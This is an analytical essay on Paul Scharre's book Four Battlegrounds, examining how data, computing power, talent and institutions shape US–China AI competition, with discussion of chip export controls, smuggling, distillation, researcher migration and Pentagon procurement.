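# Paul Scharre's Four Battlegrounds: data, compute, talent and institutions in US–China AI competition

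## The book and its theory of national AI power

*Four Battlegrounds: Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a 2023 book by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre on how artificial intelligence (AI) may shift power between countries, above all between the United States and China. Scharre argues that a country's strength in AI depends on four things: data, computing power, talent and institutions. He also argues that the United States and other democracies need to lead in AI, partly because it strengthens authoritarian rule and China's government already uses it to watch its citizens.

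Scharre studied physics and then led a reconnaissance team in the US Army Rangers, with tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to *The AI Battlefield* (2023), a profile by his old university, WashU. He then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. He now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington.

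The book came out on 28 February 2023, according to the think tank CNAS's summary, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). OpenAI had released ChatGPT three months earlier, so Scharre must have written nearly all of the book's 496 pages before most people had used such a chatbot. Much of the AI he describes is narrow, such as systems that recognise faces, play games or fly a simulated dogfight. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is impatient with Scharre's forecasts of slow progress but still credits him with making no claim that an AI had disproved by the time the book was published.

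### The industrial analogy

Scharre starts from the Industrial Revolution. In *America Can Win the AI Race*, an April 2023 CNAS essay, he points out that Europe, China and India had roughly equal shares of world manufacturing in 1790. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China six and India less than two. Within Europe, Britain and Germany industrialised quickly and overtook Russia. Economic strength then became military strength, as when American factories built tanks and aircraft in the Second World War.

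Industrialisation also changed what governments had to measure to judge a rival's strength. Coal and steel output became measures of power, and oil became a resource worth fighting over. Scharre told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute with a podcast on AI, that the question behind the book was what the equivalents are now and what we should be measuring. He prefers the comparison with industrialisation to the more popular one with the space race. As he explained to Iyengar (2023), in *Who's Winning the AI Race?*, industrialisation was a set of technologies that supported one another, much as AI depends on data, mobile devices and networks.

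Scharre's theory assumes that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that finds uses across most of the economy as electricity did. He makes this claim more cautiously than his publisher's copy does. Early in 2023, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, he said he thought AI would similarly transform productivity, science and war, but added that "it's a hypothesis".

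The manufacturing figures measure output after more than a century. They show that a country can lose a great deal by missing a technology of this kind, but not which inputs an observer should have watched at the start. China had plenty of coal in 1790, which if anything suggests the importance of the least tangible item on Scharre's list, the institutions that put a resource to use.

### How training works, and what it needs

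Older software, such as an airliner's autopilot, follows rules that engineers wrote, whereas a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples. It starts as a neural network, a calculation containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set more or less at random. The training program feeds in an example, say a photograph, and the network guesses whether there is a person in it. The program compares the guess with the right answer, works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this with a great many examples until the guesses become good, and the network with its final parameters is the model. Much of a chatbot model's training works the same way, except that the network guesses the next piece of a text, so the text itself supplies the answers.

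Training an AI model takes three technical inputs: algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms set the layout of the network and the method for adjusting it. Data are the examples it learns from. Computing power, or compute, comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres, and the need for it grows with the number of parameters and the quantity of data. Scharre noted in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT used thousands of these chips for weeks at a time.

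A model trained this way can fail badly on inputs unlike its training examples. Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose engineers spent a week training a system to spot Marines walking about. The engineers then challenged the Marines to reach the sensor undetected from 300 metres away, and all of them managed it, because the system had learned to recognise only walking people. Two somersaulted the whole way, one shuffled along under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree.

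### From three inputs to four battlegrounds

Scharre next asks which of these inputs one country can have while another goes without. He thinks algorithms may be important, but are too hard to keep secret and spread too fast to give any country a lasting edge. In a June 2023 podcast interview, Tech Transformed's *Power in the Age of AI with Author Paul Scharre*, he said that algorithms are "just math" and that once someone publishes a paper, everyone else knows the technique.

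Scharre has since qualified his decision to leave algorithms out of the four battlegrounds. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity with a podcast, he allowed that the leading laboratories might stop publishing and guard their methods as drug companies do, in which case algorithms could become a source of advantage. The case for the omission therefore depends on how open a handful of companies choose to be, which makes it weaker than the phrase "just math" suggests.

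Data and compute remain on Scharre's list of battlegrounds. Collecting, cleaning and preparing data for training takes work, and a firm or government that does it well has an advantage over its rivals. Compute is even easier to withhold than data, because a few firms in a few countries control certain stages of chip production. A government with authority over one of these chokepoints can cut others off from chips.

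Chips and data are useless without people, so Scharre adds talent and institutions. Talent means the researchers and engineers who build AI systems, and they are scarce. Institutions are the organisations responsible for "transforming the raw elements of data, compute, and talent into practical applications", as Scharre puts it in a passage quoted by Siddarth (2023) in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*. Asked whether he meant governments, he said "all of the above": governments, companies, universities, research labs and the networks between them. In the book he mainly has armed forces in mind. He uses historical examples to show why institutions matter. For instance, Americans invented the aeroplane, but by the Second World War having invented it gave the United States no meaningful advantage.

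In Scharre's theory, organisations turn data, chips and people into working applications, which then produce wealth and military strength. He also thinks that a country that leads in AI has more say over the norms for its use, which is why his theory of power and his worry about surveillance belong in the same book.

CSET (2021), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offered a framework for assessing AI and national power two years before Scharre's book. Scharre was still using his own framework in September 2024, when he presented it to economists at a conference. The talk became a chapter, Scharre (2025), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*.

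### The scorecard and the advice

Scharre has publicly scored the two countries at least twice. The first column below comes from his Council on Foreign Relations interview in early 2023, and the second from his 80,000 Hours interview, which CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) dates to 17 December 2025.

| Resource | Early 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | China's larger population is the wrong measure; no clear winner | "More of a wash" |
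| Compute | "Commanding lead" for the United States | "Massive advantage" for the United States, if it enforces its export controls and does not sell China the chips |
| Talent | "Tremendous advantage" for the United States | United States ahead, if its immigration policy lets people in |
| Institutions | "Very much a level playing field" | Probably level, and an open question |

Scharre's assessment hardly changed in nearly three years, except that he came to see the American leads as conditional. By the end of 2025, he described compute and talent as advantages the United States has "if we harness them", and he thought Washington was putting both at risk.

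Scharre's advice follows from the scorecard. The United States cannot do everything, he said in 2023, so it should concentrate on hardware and talent, where it has large advantages that China cannot easily match. On hardware, he wanted the country to preserve American companies' hold on the chokepoints, host a hub of leading-edge manufacturing, and limit China's access to chipmaking tools, rather than compete over every kind of chip. He was less sure about the limits on the chips themselves. On talent, he wanted more high-skilled immigration.

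### How good a theory is it?

In *Comment on Scharre*, the economist Daniel Gross calls the framework a "resource-based view" of military performance, after a school of business strategy that explains a firm's success by the resources it owns. He also relays the standard objection to that school, that owning resources is not enough without a good strategy to make them work together. Scharre's fourth item, institutions, partly answers this objection, because he wants institutions to make the other three work together. But this makes institutions different in kind from data, chips and people, which are the inputs they act on.

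The framework also doesn't specify how much weight each battleground should get. When the Tech Transformed hosts suggested that institutions mattered most, Scharre replied that all four were important and that it depended on the purpose, though for military advantage he would put institutions first. The framework also lacks a common unit for comparing countries, as tonnes of steel once provided. Scharre discusses data in terms of companies' users, compute in terms of control over chip supply, talent in terms of where the best researchers end up, and institutions through case histories. The framework doesn't specify how much of one resource would make up for a lack of another. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the volume that contains Scharre's talk, leave for future research how much effectiveness an extra investment in each battleground adds and how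 to choose between stockpiling hardware and developing people.

Which country is ahead depends on the missing rule for combining the four resources. Suppose we score each resource out of ten, using made-up numbers that roughly fit Scharre's table. The United States gets 5 for data, 9 for compute, 8 for talent and 5 for institutions, and China gets 5 for each. If power is the sum of the scores, the United States leads 27 to 20. *The Weakest Link*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), instead treats a country as only as strong as its weakest input. Under that rule, the two countries tie at 5. Readers of the book have reached both conclusions. The WashU profile describes Scharre as finding parity between the two countries, while Siddarth agrees with him that the United States is well placed to win on the four battlegrounds.

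The choice of rule also changes the advice. Under the sum, another point of American compute adds as much as a point of anything else, so building on existing strengths is sensible if it is cheaper than repairing weaknesses. Under the weakest-link rule, that extra point adds nothing to the American score, but denying chips to China becomes more attractive, because cutting Chinese compute from 5 to 3 lowers China's whole score. The case for export controls can therefore be strong when the case for enlarging America's own lead in compute is weak, and we can't tell from Scharre's framework which of the two we are relying on.

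Scharre would rank institutions first for military advantage, and he rates the two countries about equal on them, yet he advises Washington to concentrate on hardware and talent. This is defensible, because an existing advantage may be easier to keep than a bureaucracy is to reform. By December 2025, though, he was calling American laboratories' lead over Chinese ones "effectively negligible" for society at large, because the technology spreads so quickly and what counts is adoption. If he is right, a strategy built on chips and researchers needs a further argument to show how the lead lasts long enough to matter.

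It also isn't obvious why there should be four items. ARI adds energy, because a data centre is useless without electricity. It sees possible Chinese advantages in energy, data and talent, which contradicts Scharre's scoring on talent. One could count electricity as part of compute, but then the American lead in compute would no longer depend on chips alone. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), names only compute capacity and access to data as the foundations now replacing population and military size.

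The theory's claim about compute would be weakened if Chinese firms stayed close to the frontier for years while truly short of advanced chips, and not merely smuggling them. Its view of algorithms would be weakened if a laboratory held a long lead by keeping a method secret, and its claim about talent if foreign researchers stopped coming to the United States and American laboratories did not lose ground. The claim about institutions is harder to test, because it can never fail if whoever used a technology well is then judged to have had the better institutions. To make it a prediction, someone would have to measure institutions beforehand, for example by how long an army takes to get a working commercial product into soldiers' hands.

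In Gross's more forgiving reading, the four resources indicate what a country could do in a crisis more than what it can do today. Germany led in military technology at the start of the Second World War, but the United States led by the end because it already had the science, trained people and factories to mobilise. This reading makes the resources worth accumulating, even though Gross saw no AI revolution on the battlefield yet. It also makes comparing who is ahead today less informative.

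The LessWrong reviewer found it odd to call data, compute, talent and institutions battlegrounds and asked, "Wouldn't resources be a better description?" Reichberg, in a note for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, takes the word to mean the main arenas in which countries compete over AI. That reading suits compute and talent, the two on which Scharre wants the United States to concentrate. Countries can fight over them in a fairly literal sense, since one side can block the other's chip purchases or hire its scientists away. "Resources" suits institutions and most data better. If the Pentagon learns to buy software faster, the People's Liberation Army loses nothing it had, and a company in one country can usually train on a text without using it up for anyone else.

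## Data and computing power

### Does a larger population mean better data?

Scharre argues that comparisons of AI training data should count each company's users worldwide rather than each country's internet users, because companies train the models. People in Washington have often concluded that Chinese companies will have the most data, and will therefore win at AI, because China has more internet users than the United States or Europe and its government faces few limits on watching them. But American companies have users all over the world. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that Facebook and YouTube each had over 2 billion users, while WeChat, the dominant Chinese messaging app, had 1.2 billion. Apart from TikTok, Chinese apps had struggled to find users abroad.

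Scharre also doubts that the state's surveillance helps Chinese companies much. The Communist Party has restricted companies' use of consumer data, partly because of a series of privacy scandals and partly, he thinks, because it wants to keep surveillance powers for itself. The United States has no comparable federal law. Data for one task also rarely helps with another, so a huge collection of Chinese faces won't make a system good at recognising other faces or at flying a fighter aircraft.

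The book's example is a 2018 deal in which Zimbabwe hired the Chinese firm CloudWalk to build a national facial-recognition system, with cameras at airports, railways and bus stations. In *How AI became ‘the autocrat’s new toolkit’*, an excerpt from the book, Scharre writes that Zimbabwe also agreed to let CloudWalk send data on millions of faces back to China, which would help the firm's software recognise people with darker skin. CloudWalk had to go abroad for this data even though China has more than a billion people. But the deal was part of China's Belt and Road Initiative, a state programme of overseas infrastructure, so it also suggests that Beijing's diplomacy can get companies data that China's own population can't supply.

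In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether state surveillance helps companies. They identified nearly 8,000 Chinese facial-recognition firms and searched about three million government contracts for the ones these firms had won. A police contract often lets a firm train its software on police video, but it also brings money and prestige. To isolate the effect of the data, the economists compared contracts from police forces that had many surveillance cameras with contracts from forces that had few. Firms working for the forces with more cameras went on to release substantially more commercial software.

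In facial recognition, then, the state's data does reach companies and helps them sell to other customers. Scharre has since allowed for this, telling 80,000 Hours that a Chinese facial-recognition company would have an advantage over an American one. The study doesn't contradict his point about separate tasks, because the benefit it measures stayed within one industry. It also counts software releases, which are a weak measure of the software's quality.

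Language models affect the comparison of US and Chinese data more than the police contracts do, because China's larger population is little help in training them. They learn mostly from text, much of it from the public web, which a company in Hangzhou can download as easily as one in San Francisco. English accounts for over 40% of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, and Chinese for about 5%.

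Developers have also learned to generate data. For example, a model can write thousands of solutions to a mathematics problem, a program can check which of them reach the right answer, and the developer can train the next model on those. Producing this synthetic data requires computing time instead of users, so part of the competition over data has become a competition over compute.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 model in January 2025, using about 800,000 examples to improve smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, called this "the mass IP theft of the AI age" and told the US Senate that Chinese laboratories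 do it at scale. Feith worked on technology policy in the Trump White House and wants tighter export controls. He didn't estimate how much of Chinese models' ability comes from distillation, which would be hard for outsiders to do.

Scharre's later view that data is "more of a wash" looks right for language models, though user counts are only a small part of the reason. If a rival can get some of the value of a company's data by asking the company's model questions, the company keeps its lead in data only while it can detect and block the copying.

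### How the chip supply chain gives Washington leverage

An AI chip goes through several stages of production, some of which depend on very few suppliers. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia lay out the chip's billions of transistors with specialised design software, most of it American. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then uses light to print the layout on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. About 90 percent of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, mainly from the foundry company TSMC. Cloud companies then install the chips by the thousand in data centres.

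The United States makes few of these chips, but foundries can't make them without American software and tools, and Washington claims authority over the resulting chips. Scharre gives the example of a Chinese company that designs a chip, has TSMC make it in Taiwan, and ships it home. American rules forbid this if the chip's performance exceeds a set threshold. Washington used the same power to cut Huawei off from advanced chips in 2020, which crippled the company's 5G business.

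On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended the approach to all of China, restricting sales of the best AI chips and of the equipment and software for making advanced chips. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) discusses this alongside a change of aim announced the month before by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. The United States had mainly tried to stop sales that had a military use or would make it lose its advantage, but now it wanted "as large of a lead as possible". It acted without its allies, which was a weakness because it controls 90 percent of the equipment market only together with Japan and the Netherlands. Early in 2023 both countries said they would join in.

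Scharre called the restrictions on equipment the "linchpin". If China could buy the machines, a ban on chips would only work until it had built enough factories. He was critical of the ban on chips, however. In CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023), he called the October policy "a mistake" that gave up long-term leverage and would speed up China's drive to make its own chips.

In *To Stay Ahead of China in AI*, an essay for *TIME*, Scharre argued that the ban gives suppliers a strong commercial incentive to remove American technology from their products, because Chinese companies import over $400 billion of chips a year. The ban also covers more chips over time, since its threshold is fixed while ordinary chips get faster. He preferred to keep Chinese commercial firms dependent on American technology, refuse sales for military use or human rights abuses, and save a wider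 cut-off for when it was needed. By December 2025 his emphasis had shifted, and he argued that an American lead in compute depended on enforcing the controls.

### Could China compete without the best chips?

Scharre said in early 2023 that without the hardware, China "simply can't compete" in the most advanced AI. DeepSeek seemed to refute him two years later. Its V3 model performed about as well as leading American ones, and the company put the cost of training it at $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated that figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers the final training run, which used 2,048 chips for about eight weeks. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's report states, as well as wages and the price of buying the chips.

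The chips were Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China after the October 2022 rules. The H800 calculated nearly as fast as Nvidia's best chip, the H100, but had slower links between chips to stay under the limit. Washington banned the H800 a year later. DeepSeek's engineers found clever ways around the slow links, but they were working with some of the best chips in the world.

Smuggling makes Scharre's prediction even harder to test. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Chinese companies also used chips without importing them. From May 2025, a gap in American rules apparently let their subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia buy Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Blackwell, until the Commerce Department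 clarified the rules on 31 May 2026. Other companies rented time in foreign data centres, which Washington did not restrict until 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it then began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies.

American policy on legal sales has meanwhile changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China. It lifted the block in July, and in December it agreed to sales of the H200, which Feith considers far beyond anything China can produce at scale. Washington eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, but by then Beijing was holding up the chips. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived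 (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August but had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

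So China has never been without advanced chips, and the strict form of the prediction remains untested. Its supply has been restricted and irregular, though, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Ahmed (2026) gave the most recent figure on 27 November, warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. He named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. If the gap widens once American companies block distillation, that will be some evidence of how much Chinese laboratories had relied on it.

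The measured size of the gap depends on the test. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's finding that it had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March. On one set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 at 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 100. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, the scores were 44 and 78. CAISI also combined its tests on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

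Scharre was therefore right that China would not lead, but "simply can't compete" was much too strong. An eight-month lag still leaves China able to compete, especially since CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven tests.

### What a count of chips leaves out

Chinese models are only eight months behind, a lag that looks small next to the difference in chip production. Feith's testimony gives estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in units of the B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They put American production in 2026 at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000, which makes American production about 43 to 111 times as large. If compute decides who leads, a difference of that size would suggest a longer lag.

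Part of the answer is that these figures cover one year's production by one Chinese company. They leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors and every chip that China already had or imported. Smuggled chips alone could matter more than Huawei's output. Even at a generous four H100s per B300, the middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents equals 165,000 B300s, more than the highest estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. Some of the American chips also leave America. Nvidia sells worldwide, and some of its customers abroad have rented computing time to Chinese companies.

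A developer also needs only enough chips for the model it wants to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If a B300 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its rated speed, it completes 8.64 × 10^21 in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 operations would need about 11,600 chips for that long. Huawei's lowest estimated output would be enough for five such runs at once, if its chips worked together as well as Nvidia's do.

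Laboratories still need the other chips for experiments and for serving customers. A country with a fortieth of the chips can run far fewer copies of a model. The shortage may therefore limit how widely China can use its best models more than it limits their quality. That should worry Beijing if Scharre is right that adoption will matter more than a lead of a few months.

The count excludes electricity. A B300 needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so 6.89 million of them would draw nearly 14 gigawatts, or close to 3 percent of average American electricity use. The United States would need that much extra supply to install all of one year's chips at home. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has been adding power stations much faster. It has enough power to get the same result from a larger number of less efficient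 chips, provided it can make enough of them.

China is currently short of chips and has spare electricity, so leaving electricity out of Scharre's framework doesn't change the assessment of who is ahead. But including it could make the American position look weaker, because a chip adds nothing to national power during a two-year wait for a grid connection.

### The case against the controls

Critics of the controls can point to precedents. *The End of Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the United States tried to keep China two generations behind in processors in the early 2000s, and that one result was that China tried harder to build its own chip industry. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) adds that Huawei came back in 2023 with an advanced phone processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. It also argues that the chip shortage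 pushed DeepSeek and others towards more efficient methods, but it grants that the controls slowed China's access to the best chips and tools.

Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable controls, so it would have pursued chips anyway. This shows that such a drive can happen without controls, but it doesn't rule out that controls speed one up. He has better evidence on the controls' results. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he expects the gap to widen. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study comparing today's controls with those of the Cold War, likewise reports equipment shortages and factories that produce too few usable chips.

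Four years on, Huawei's low output supports Scharre's view that equipment was the part that mattered. It gives less support to his fear that the ban on chips would soon make China independent. His argument about leverage has stronger support, because Beijing has left 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong and so can't be very worried about losing access to them. Neither side can prove whether Beijing would have been so determined without the 2022 ban. The largest remaining gap in the controls, as Feith himself says, is that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China much of the equipment, parts and servicing it needs to expand its factories.

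### Do algorithms belong on the list after all?

Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. This doesn't by itself contradict Scharre's theory, which includes compute but leaves out algorithms because he expected them to spread, however important they were. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need chips to find out which new methods work.

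China's government seems to think it can keep some methods at home. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts anything already public through research papers or open-source releases, which Scharre said nobody could control. The proposal suggests that governments now consider companies' unpublished methods worth protecting.

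The longer a laboratory keeps its algorithms secret, the more compute its rivals need to match it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about sixfold each year. At that rate, a laboratory that learns every new method eight months late needs about 3.3 times as much compute as the leader to match it. After two years of complete secrecy it would need 36 times as much, which is close to the lower of the two chip ratios. Chinese models have mostly trailed by less than a year, so either the methods leak or Chinese researchers find their own. Scharre can leave algorithms off his list while that continues, but not if American laboratories learn to keep their methods secret for two years.

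## Talent and institutions

Scharre argues that the United States leads in talent because it employs many of the best AI researchers China educates. In a 2023 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that over half of China's top computer-science undergraduates go to the United States for graduate school, and that 90 percent of those who take a doctorate there stay. He thought China "simply cannot compete with" this. Although China has 1.4 billion people and the United States 330 million, the United States has more talent to choose from because it recruits from the whole world while China recruits at home.

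### How to count top researchers

Figures like these go back to *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), a study by MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. MacroPolo randomly sampled 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepted about a fifth of submissions, and looked up all 675 authors. It counts anyone who co-authored an accepted paper as "top-tier", which it takes to mean roughly the best 20 percent of the field. It counts researchers as Chinese if their first degree came from a Chinese university. Of the Chinese researchers in the sample, 56 percent were in the United States and 34 percent in China. Of the Chinese researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States, 88 percent had stayed.

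This supports Scharre's stay rate better than his claim about undergraduates. The sample contains only people who had already published at NeurIPS, and in 2019 a student who went to Stanford probably had a better chance of publishing there than an equally good one who stayed in China. We can therefore use the 56 percent figure to see where China's successful researchers had ended up, but not to estimate what share of its best students had left.

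### The espionage objection

Scharre accepts that some of these researchers take what they learn back to China, or pass it on without leaving the United States. China runs more than 200 programmes for recruiting scientists abroad. He wants more screening before people arrive and more investigation of theft afterwards. But he thinks the United States gains far more than it loses, and that cutting off the flow would be one of the biggest mistakes it could make. MacroPolo estimated that if every China-educated researcher in its sample had to return to China, the United States would lose 29 percent of its top-tier researchers, China would more than double its own, and the American lead would shrink by two-thirds.

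Counting people doesn't fully answer the objection, because the damage from theft depends on what is stolen. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing the company's AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. But enforcement can also do harm. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, point out that many high-profile cases against Chinese researchers collapsed. In a 2021 survey they cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Scharre wants both more investigations and a warm welcome for Chinese researchers, which is possible only if investigators are usually right.

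### Who stayed, and who stopped coming

Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also checked how many researchers stayed. They looked up where the 100 Chinese researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The margin of error is about seven points either way, but even 80 percent would be high after six years of worsening US–China relations. The ten who moved to Chinese institutions matter more than their number suggests. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best open-weight models.

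Fewer people are arriving to replace them. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise for NeurIPS 2022, and in March 2026 The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
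| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Still in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | about a third | 58% | 68% |

Scharre told 80,000 Hours in late 2025 that top Chinese scientists "usually don't stay in China". That was true in 2019 but no longer true by 2022. Carnegie China found a similar result for 2025, with 40.6 percent of top researchers working in China and 34.2 percent in the United States, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

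NeurIPS papers probably exaggerate the shift toward China. Chinese scientists often need them for promotion, as The Economist notes, while many of the best people in America work for secretive companies. The conference has also grown. Multiplying the accepted papers by the average number of authors gives roughly 3,300 authors at American institutions in 2019 and 11,000 in 2025, counting people once for each paper they wrote. The American pool has therefore more than tripled, while the Chinese one has grown about twentyfold from a small base.

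DeepSeek's staff are evidence that a Chinese laboratory can get close to the frontier with mostly researchers who never left China. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers behind the company's first five papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 53.5 percent had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

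Zegart and Johnston's sample doesn't support their conclusion that American institutions are training researchers who then leave. Of the authors in it who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. But people who write papers for a Chinese company mostly live in China, so those with American experience were bound to be mostly returnees. A study of how many Chinese researchers leave America has to start with a group who were in America, as Sheehan and Zhuang's did.

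### What American visa policy has changed

In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. The Star's *Trump’s H-1B crackdown is starting to drive tech talent back to India* (2026) describes a man who moved back to India with his wife and two children after 15 years in America. Such stories don't show how many AI researchers the country has lost because of the policy.

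The AI Index from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, provides a better measure. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell 89 percent between 2017 and the latest count, and 80 percent in the last year. For every 100 people who came in 2017, about 55 came in the second-to-last year and 11 in the last, so about half of the fall came in the last year. Fortune (2026) adds that more researchers were still entering the country than leaving it.

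The fee can explain only part of this, because it came late in the period and doesn't apply to foreign students who switch to an H-1B from inside the country, as many people with American doctorates do in order to stay. The Economist also blames cuts to research funding and growing suspicion of Chinese applicants. Purdue University, for example, withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' links to China.

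China attracts few foreign AI researchers. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China's gains in talent come from keeping its own graduates. Scharre was right that Washington could squander its advantage, but he underestimated how well China could do without recruiting foreign scientists.

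### Aircraft carriers and the case for institutions

Scharre thinks finding the best way to use a technology matters more than having it first. His favourite example is carrier aviation between the world wars. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and its aircraft technology was among the best in the world. But that same year it gave responsibility for naval aviation to the new Royal Air Force, which cared more about bombers. The Royal Navy didn't regain control until just before the Second World War. The US Navy kept its own pilots and experimented with its first carrier, the Langley. Its crews learned to park aircraft on the deck instead of taking each one below after it landed, so the ship could operate far more of them. By 1941 the United States and Japan were both well ahead of Britain.

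The example supports Scharre's argument up to 1941. Japan then lost to the United States even though it had used carriers just as inventively, largely because American shipyards and flight schools could replace losses and Japan's could not. Resources had much more to do with who won the war than the institutions that determined which navies were ready at its start.

Scharre adds more systematic evidence in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). The political scientist Stephen Biddle studied land wars from 1956 to 1992 and found that the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart. If opponents have similar weapons, something else must usually decide the result. But a large technological lead may deter opponents from fighting at all, and a study of actual wars can't detect that effect.

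### The Pentagon as a customer

In 1960 the US Defense Department paid for 36 percent of all the world's research and development, so it could decide that rockets mattered and shape how they developed. Its share is now about 3 percent, Scharre told the Carnegie Council. The leading AI companies make most of their money from other customers, and the department has to buy from them through a system it built for ordering ships and aircraft.

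Small companies suffer most from compliance paperwork. Scharre interviewed a start-up that was among the first to use deep learning to recognise objects in radar images. One of its first hires had to be a compliance officer, and it eventually sold itself to General Dynamics, a large defence contractor that could handle the paperwork.

Large contracts don't always help either. In 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud-computing contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, meant to give the armed forces a shared place to store data and run AI. Amazon sued, alleging political interference by President Trump, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. It split a replacement contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2022. The dispute delayed the project by about three years, during which commercial AI advanced from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.

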